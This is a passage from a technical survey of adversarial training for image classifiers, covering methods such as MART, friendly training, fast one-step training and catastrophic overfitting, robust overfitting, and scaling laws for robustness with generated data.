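TRADES applies the same penalty to every input, including those the network misclassifies without any attack. Wang and colleagues tested whether these inputs need different treatment. They found that an eight-layer network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 misclassified 13% of the unaltered training images. They then selected an equal number of correctly classified images and retrained the network, treating one of the two groups differently from the rest of the training set.

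Leaving the misclassified images unattacked sharply reduced the final robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified ones unattacked hardly changed it. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD also made little difference. Adding a divergence penalty like that of TRADES to the misclassified images clearly helped, and helped more than adding it to the correctly classified ones. For misclassified images, the loss minimised in training seemed to matter more than the strength of the attack.

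Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), uses the following loss, where p_y is the probability of the correct label and p_w is the highest probability of any wrong label:

−ln p_y(x + δ) − ln(1 − p_w(x + δ)) + β × (1 − p_y(x)) × KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

−ln p_y(x + δ) is the loss from PGD training, and the attack maximises only this term. The term with p_w lowers the probability of the most likely wrong label. The rest is the TRADES penalty multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), a factor that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability on the unaltered input.

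In the earlier example, the clean probability was 0.9, so MART multiplies the penalty by 0.1, reducing it from 1.36 to 0.14 with β = 6. If an input's correct label gets a probability of 0.3 when clean and 0.1 when attacked, the divergence is smaller, at 0.154, but the multiplier is 0.7, so the penalty is larger, at 0.65. The continuous multiplier also avoids a hard division into right and wrong, which would give the trainer no gradient to follow.

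On WideResNet-34-10, with each method measured at its best point in training, MART reached 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.40% for TRADES and 52.68% for PGD training. Under the CW attack, MART reached 54.58%, TRADES 51.98% and PGD training 50.73%. Robustness fell when Wang and colleagues removed either the multiplier or the divergence term.

Researchers disagree on how to handle misclassified inputs. *A3T* (2022) attributes the mistakes to nearby training examples of other classes, which keep the network from fitting the input. Its method therefore alters misclassified inputs to lower the loss, whereas an attack alters inputs to raise it. This is meant to reduce the influence of misclassified inputs on the decision boundary.

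### Curriculum and friendly training: weakening the attack

Images altered by the worst allowed change may be poor training examples, especially early in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that the later steps of PGD often push an image far past the decision boundary, among images of another class. The network then has to give different labels to inputs it represents similarly. To show this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted its internal representations. The two classes were clearly separated for unaltered images, heavily mixed for images attacked with 20 PGD steps, and mostly separated when PGD stopped as soon as it had fooled the network.

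A curriculum deals with the problem by starting with a weak attack and strengthening it during training. Bai and colleagues describe two versions. Curriculum adversarial training, by Cai and colleagues, begins with a few PGD steps and adds more once the network is accurate against the current attack. Dynamic, by Wang and colleagues, measures how close the attack is to a point where no small change would raise the loss. It accepts attacks farther from that point early in training and requires closer ones later.

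Zhang, Xu and colleagues' friendly adversarial training adjusts the attack for each image. It runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then takes up to τ more steps, within a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 10 steps, if the network first misclassifies an image at step 3, the attack stops there when τ = 0 and at step 5 when τ = 2. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for all 10 steps. As the network becomes more robust, it takes more steps to cause a misclassification, so the attack grows stronger without a schedule. Stopping early also saves gradient computations. Setting τ to the maximum number of steps makes the method the same as PGD training.

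Robust accuracy depends on whether an allowed change fools the network, not on how high the loss is. This is the argument for training on barely misclassified copies, even though doing so seems to abandon the min-max problem by no longer using the highest loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proved that the clean loss plus the loss on such a copy, with a small margin added, is still an upper bound on the robust error. This bound is tighter than one that uses the maximum loss, but it holds only if the search finds a misclassified copy whenever one exists.

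They reported higher clean accuracy than PGD training with comparable robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues also credit curricula with improving clean accuracy while preserving robustness. In Wang, Zou and colleagues' comparison using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dynamic instead had higher robust accuracy than PGD training (49.40% against 47.55% under 20-step PGD, and 46.94% against 45.98% under CW) but lower clean accuracy (83.33% against 84.44%).

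### A separate ε for each input

PGD training uses the same ε for every image, although some images lie closer to another class than others do. Bai and colleagues describe several methods that set ε separately for each image. Instance-adaptive adversarial training, by Balaji and collaborators, gives each training image the largest ε for which every image in its perturbation set still belongs to the same class. This recovers some clean accuracy but slightly lowers robustness. Customized adversarial training, by Cheng and collaborators, also discourages overconfident predictions by making the training labels less certain.

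Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and collaborators, tries to increase each image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. It estimates the margin by looking for the smallest change that fools the network, and trains on the image with that change. The change might be 3/255 for one image and 10/255 for another, up to a fixed cap. An image that the network already misclassifies has no margin to increase, so MMA trains on it unaltered. Wang and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that leaving these images unaltered makes the network less robust.

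Bai and colleagues cite evidence that in many standard datasets, images of different classes are farther apart than the usual ε. If so, using the same ε for every image does not force the network to learn contradictory labels, and the problem is how training places the decision boundary rather than the fixed ε.

The measured gain from MMA over PGD training is small and depends on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 comparison, MMA had 48.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.55% for PGD training, but under CW it had 45.77%, compared with 45.98%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested published networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks in which an input counts as fooled if any of them succeeds. The accuracy of an MMA network fell from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%, below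 the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

### Comparing the variants on equal terms

Bai and colleagues' table of published accuracies is unreliable as a ranking. It lists TRADES at 84.03%, far above MART at 55.45%, but the TRADES figure comes from a weak version of the CW attack. The same network scored 49.14% under 20-step PGD. The friendly training entry uses ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit. The logit pairing entry is 27.9%, which Engstrom and colleagues could not reproduce on the released network.

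AutoAttack gives a fairer comparison, although the networks still differ in size and training. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack for the TRADES network, 9 points higher than for Mądry and colleagues' network. Rice, Wong and Kolter's network scored 53.42%. They used plain PGD training on a wider network and stopped before it overfitted.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained several of these methods on the same two networks. Their results on CIFAR-10 include:

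| Training method | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: CW | WRN-50-2: clean | WRN-50-2: PGD | WRN-50-2: CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.0% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 81.2% | 46.7% | 45.6% | 72.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | 79.6% | 48.8% | 45.9% | 74.0% | 44.4% | 40.8% |
| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 69.9% | 46.8% | 42.3% |

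On ResNet-18, MART was the most robust method and PGD training was the least robust. On WRN-50-2, a larger network, PGD training had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods. It was also the most robust under the CW attack and within 0.3 points of MART under the PGD attack. Results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, also depended on the network. Under both attacks, TRADES was more robust than PGD training on ResNet-18 but less robust on WRN-50-2.

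MART's advantage over PGD training on ResNet-18 was 5.5 points against PGD attacks but only 2.1 against CW attacks. Some of the gain from its loss may therefore be resistance to attacks that maximise cross-entropy, as PGD does, rather than general robustness. Wang and colleagues had found an 8.9-point advantage against CW on the same kind of network, so the details of training also matter.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also proposed an objective that gives less weight to the altered inputs with the highest loss. It improves a different measure, the share of random perturbations that leave the network's answer correct. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, at the largest perturbation scale they tested, this share was 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for PGD training. Accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 45.8% to 32.5%, so the method suits inputs with random noise better than inputs chosen by an attacker.

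## Can robust training be done cheaply?

Robust training now takes much less computation than it used to. On standard image datasets, the best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of multi-step PGD training in roughly 40% of the time. That comparison leaves out the tuning that many of these methods need and the runs in which robustness suddenly collapses.

### Where the cost comes from

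An ordinary training step needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output and loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. With ten-step PGD, the attack needs ten of each and the weight update needs one more of each, for a total of 22 passes instead of two. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training a wide CIFAR-10 network took them 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, compared with 780 for ordinary training.

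### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues' method gets both gradients from one backward pass. The pass already runs from the loss back to the first layer's weights, and extending it to the input costs almost nothing. For each batch of images, the trainer:

1. Adds the current perturbation to the images and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. Updates the weights with one gradient.
3. Moves the perturbation by ε along the sign of the other gradient, and clips it to the allowed range.
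4. Repeats this m times on the same batch, then carries the perturbation over to the next batch as a starting point.

The trainer uses each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by m to keep the total computation the same. With m = 8, a budget of 200 epochs becomes 25. More repetition lowered accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, from 91.5% with m = 2 to 83.9% with m = 10.

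With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes and reached 46.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. Seven-step PGD training reached 45.5%. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, free training reached 43% robust accuracy in about two days on four graphics processors. At ε = 4/255, two-step PGD training reached higher robust accuracy than free training (36.3% versus 31.8%) but took 3.5 times as long.

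### "Fast" training

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM. Its method starts at a random point in the perturbation set, takes one gradient step of 1.25ε, and clips the result. Each update needs two backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights.

Tramèr and colleagues had already trained on FGSM with a random start, but their networks were not robust to PGD. Their starting points covered less of the perturbation set than Wong and colleagues' did, and their gradient step was half as long. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST over ten runs. The older one averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points, and the new one averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of under one point. They also computed the exact robustness of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The FGSM-trained network was provably robust on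 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%, so in this case FGSM training did produce robustness that was not due to testing with a weak attack.

Much of the method's speed came from elsewhere. Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from competitions in fast ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a few epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic. They measured the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

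| Method | Original version | With the borrowed techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD training | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Free training, m = 8 | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Fast training | – | 6.3 minutes |

The original versions also used a different network. On equal terms, fast training was less than three times as fast as PGD training. PGD training could also reach a higher robust accuracy, 50.7% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for fast training. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, fast training matched the robustness of free training in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

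### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also named the main weakness of one-step training, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's robust accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero within a short stretch of training while its accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. Without the random start, their CIFAR-10 network ended with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also collapsed with a random start when they lengthened the step to 16/255.

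*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run that collapsed at around epoch 23, when PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 25 batches and found that the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The overfitting that affects multi-step training is much more gradual.

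The FGSM loss alone does not reveal the collapse, so Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy fell sharply. Stopping early kept the run without a random start from collapsing, but limited it to 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy.

### Why the collapse happens

FGSM finds exactly the worst allowed change if the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input is the same throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. The value is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the gradients are unrelated. For example, if the gradient is (2, 1) at the image and (1, −2) at a nearby point, the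 cosine is 0. FGSM would raise both pixels, but raising the second one lowers the loss at the nearby point.

Alignment fell sharply at the moment of collapse. This is the gradient masking described earlier. FGSM then picks harmless points, and training on them does not straighten the loss surface. Even a network with a single convolutional layer can collapse, and one filter is enough to cause this curvature.

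Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the perturbation set, where each pixel changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety within the set was not essential. They argued that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At ε = 8/255, clipping leaves the average random-start perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

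A shorter perturbation only moves the problem to a larger ε. Training worked up to ε = 9/255 with the random start, compared with 6/255 without it, but robust accuracy collapsed to 0% at 10/255. At 16/255, even with early stopping, it reached only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

Pan investigated why the network does not recover by moving its weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along the way, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, so training had almost no gradient pushing the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another account, in which the network learns to treat the attack's pattern as a backdoor trigger, a planted signal that determines the answer.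 The accounts are compatible, since a network could learn such a pattern by curving its loss surface.

### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. This keeps FGSM accurate enough to train on, even at larger ε, but it slows training because the gradients themselves have to be differentiated. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared about twenty methods using the same networks, data and schedule. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, GradAlign took 10 hours and PGD training took 7.9.

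N-FGSM, which de Jorge and collaborators introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022), adds only noise. It draws the noise from a wider range than ε, treats the noisy image as a new training image, and takes an FGSM step from there without clipping the total change back to ε. The perturbation can therefore be larger than ε, so shortening it cannot be the only way noise helps. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) proposes that training on noisy images makes the network's gradients less sensitive to noise, as local linearity requires. Of four kinds of data augmentation tested there, only noise increased local linearity.

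In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, N-FGSM took about a third as long to train as GradAlign and had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (47.8% versus 48.0%).

### SORA and the hidden cost of tuning

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method may still take a lot of computation if it needs a new search for settings on every dataset. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, PGD training took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM, so trying four settings of N-FGSM would take longer than one PGD run.

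Teymourian and colleagues first describe a symptom they call epsilon overfitting. They took a network that had collapsed while training at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes, so a smaller change could cause more errors.

SORA adjusts the attack's step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. Along direction p, the loss initially rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries of g. After the step, the rate is p·g′. If a step has halved the rate, a quadratic approximation puts the peak of the loss at twice that step. SORA uses this reasoning to set:

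α* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − v))

Here v is a running average of p·g′/‖g‖₁ over earlier batches, α₀ is 0.02 and α_max is 2ε. If v is 1 or more, SORA uses α_max. At ε = 8/255, a nearly linear loss with v = 0.9 gives the maximum step of 16/255, while v = 0.2 gives about 6/255. SORA then draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each colour value. The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, as in free training.

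PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the same two gradients, g and g′, can serve as a warning signal. In one FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before PGD and FGSM accuracy visibly separated.

Teymourian and colleagues used one group of settings for SORA throughout and the best published settings for each competing method. The differences were largest on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images:

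| Method | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER, which penalises abnormal attacked images | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Published settings mostly come from experiments on CIFAR-like data, so this comparison tests how well those settings transfer rather than each method's best possible performance. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for several competing methods, but found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or some that substantially reduced performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

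The adaptive step size matters mainly on hard datasets. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw of step sizes cut it only to 45.4%.

### The quadratic upper bound loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack alone and changed the loss that the trainer minimises. Write z for the logits of the clean image, z′ for those of the attacked image, and ∇L(z) for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. Cross-entropy curves only gently as the logits change (the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix is at most ½), which gives:

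L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The trainer minimises the right-hand side of the bound. Suppose an attack moves the logits of two labels from (2, 0) to (1, 1), where the first label is correct. The loss on the attacked image is 0.69, and the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87. The last term, 0.50, penalises any large change in the logits, even one that does little harm to the prediction.

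The inequality holds for whichever perturbation the attack supplies, so it does not bound the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and a poor attack can still spoil the training. With Wong and colleagues' fast training, the new loss reduced accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 38.5%, a drop that You and Lee attribute to misleading perturbations.

The new loss helped most other methods. It raised N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0%, while training time rose from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. Ten-step PGD training took 2.34 hours and reached 48.3%, or 49.9% with the new loss, so N-FGSM still trailed it. A second version moves gradually from the bound back to the ordinary loss during training, which usually improves clean accuracy but loses some of the extra robustness.

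### The remaining gap to multi-step training

Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the broadest comparison under equal conditions. The figures below are averages over three runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-10: minutes | Tiny ImageNet: AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 | 10.2% | 255 |
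| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 |
| Free training | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 |
| Fast training | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |

LIET, which removes label information during training, nearly matches PGD training on both datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between a batch's clean and attacked outputs, nearly matches it only on CIFAR-10. PGD training scored just 44.3% on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging, but all the fast methods used averaging, so this score is not a fair baseline for them.

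Pan's own method came even closer, with 50.45% on CIFAR-10. It penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images in two ways, and it resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.2%, slightly above PGD training's 26.9%, with about half the computation.

It also illustrates Teymourian and colleagues' point about tuning. A penalty weight that worked on CIFAR-10 cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.2%, and Pan had to search for a new value. Without the safeguard, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. None of the four runs with it collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard was also sensitive to its threshold. In one run, resetting after a drop of 10 points instead of 8 left the network with 7.9% robust accuracy.

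## Do more data and larger models make networks more robust?

More data and larger models do make networks more robust, but with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 74% for a larger one trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images. The most thorough study of the trend predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

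### The gap between training and test images

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was nearly the same for training and test images.

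The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) measured 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images after 200 epochs of PGD training. It put the gap in ordinary training at less than 10 points.

### Why robustness takes more examples

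Schmidt and colleagues showed in a simplified problem that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of d numbers:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a list of d unknown numbers, each typically about 1 in size, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A simple learning method multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

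Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. After a single training example, each weight is the correct value plus noise about five times as large. The classifier still works because its score is a sum of 10,000 terms, and the noise in them mostly cancels. On a new example with label +1, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always positive.

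An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier linear example. The noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum, which is about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and the classifier is wrong slightly more than half the time. Averaging four training examples halves the noise. The attack then lowers the score by about 5,400, which leaves an average score of 4,600 with a standard deviation of about 1,350, and the classifier is almost always right again.

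Schmidt and colleagues set the noise at a level where one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. At that level, 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small. Increasing d from 10,000 to a million therefore requires ten times as many examples. They also proved that any learning method, linear or not, does little better than guessing under attack if it has fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples.

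Whether robustness requires more examples depends on the data. In a second model of the data, every input number is either +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white image. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes the attacker's small changes. This is consistent with robustness being unusually easy to achieve on MNIST.

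More data does not necessarily reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for similar simple models, extra examples can at first widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers. In theory, large networks can also fit their training data and still be robust. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that such networks exist when the classes are well separated and other conditions hold, though some gap between training and test robustness remains. Their proof constructs the networks directly, so it does not show that PGD training would find them.

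### Robust overfitting and early stopping

With a fixed dataset, longer training can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy on test images peaked just after epoch 100, when the trainer first reduced the size of the parameter updates. It then fell for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

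| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Early stopping avoids most of this loss. The trainer sets aside some training images, measures robust accuracy on them during training, and keeps the version of the network that scores highest. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images set aside, a ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, while the best version from any point in training had 53.3%.

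Rice and colleagues tried several standard methods for reducing overfitting, including penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images. None of them alone did significantly better than early stopping. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy at their best point in training, but they also overfit and lost robustness when training continued.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

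To find the cause, Wu and colleagues moved a network's weights in random directions and measured how fast its loss on attacked images rose. The loss surface was flat around the weights early in training and became steeper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. TRADES, MART and early stopping all produced flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than full-length PGD training.

Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, makes the surface flatter by attacking the weights as well as the images:

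1. Run PGD on a batch of images as usual.
2. Change the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss on the attacked batch. The change to each layer may be at most a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, such as 0.5%.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
4. Undo the change, then update the original weights with that gradient.

Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.5 that rises to 1.5 after a small change to the weights, and another has a loss of 0.6 that rises to 0.7. The first set scores better under PGD training, while the second scores better under adversarial weight perturbation.

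The method adds about 8% to training time. On a ResNet-18, it raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.4%, so it improved on early stopping. It also removed most of the later decline. With γ at 1%, robust accuracy at the end of training was 54.7%, compared with 44.4% for PGD training. On a wider network, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points when added to PGD training and by 3.1 points when added to TRADES.

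Random changes to the weights flattened the surface only when they were nearly as large as the weights, which made the network hard to train. A flat surface alone is also not enough. Early stopping gave the flattest surface of the methods compared, but not the highest robustness on test images, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

### Unlabelled images

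Labelled images are expensive, but the stability penalty in TRADES does not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, therefore added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They took the extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and left out any that closely resembled test images.

Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, to predict a label for each new image. They then trained a second network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss. It reached 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the published TRADES network. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only with adversarial training.

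True labels for the extra images added very little. On SVHN with ε = 4/255, 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with real ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images. Carmon and colleagues also proved that all the additional examples needed for robustness in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem can be unlabelled.

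There were already signs of diminishing returns. The first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues cautioned that tuning problems made this trend hard to measure. The relevance of the images also matters, but networks still became noticeably more robust when half of the added images were random.

### Generated images

Researchers soon replaced collected images with artificial ones from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) trained a diffusion model only on CIFAR-10's own training images and used the images it generated to reach 66.1% robust accuracy. This was 9 points above the previous best result without outside data, and also above the 65.9% record set with outside data.

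*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares several image generators and finds that only images from the diffusion model improved robustness significantly, by 6.3 points at the best mix of real and generated images. Training only on a million generated images worked better than training only on the 50,000 real ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, gains of 4.6 and 8.0 points over the previous best.

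These images help even though the generator learned about CIFAR-10 only from the same 50,000 photographs. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers any procedure that starts from a given set of examples, including one that trains a generator first, so the gains suggest that earlier adversarial training had not extracted all the useful information in the original images.

### Scaling laws for robustness

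In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how far this approach could go. They trained networks on CIFAR-10-like images, using over 200 combinations of network and dataset, and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data.

The networks were eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The datasets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images, and each network trained on almost every image only once. The images came from three kinds of generator, one of which ran with five different numbers of steps to vary image quality, making seven sources in total. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero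 means the statistics match. The seven sources had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, one of their fitted formulas is:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term is the minimum loss that remains however large the network and dataset are, and it rises as image quality falls. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two sources not used to fit it.

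Their best network had 366 million parameters. It trained on 300 million different generated images, some of them used twice, for a total of about 500 million. With all 500 million counted and an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a loss of 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which here gives 73.7%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. This match makes the prediction look slightly better than it is, because the line was fitted to a PGD attack that is about a point weaker than AutoAttack.

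Most of the remaining loss would persist even with an infinitely large network and infinite data. With the same image quality, this floor is 0.561, or about 84% robust accuracy. Perfect images would lower it to 0.48, which gives the predicted plateau of about 90%. A second formula, which fits low-quality images better, has a floor of 0.52, or about 87%, so the exact height of the plateau depends on the choice of formula.

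Larger networks are not always the best use of computation. According to the scaling laws, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate when the images are high quality, and Wang, Pang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network less than a third of the size on more images, with the same total computation. The smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

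They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. 25,000 H100 processors would need around 3,000 years to do that many, whereas training their best network took a little over 10^21. The estimate is very uncertain because it extends the trend nearly a billion times beyond their largest training run. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, and an improvement in either could greatly reduce the computation needed.

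### Do attacked images still fit their labels?

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what an image shows. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

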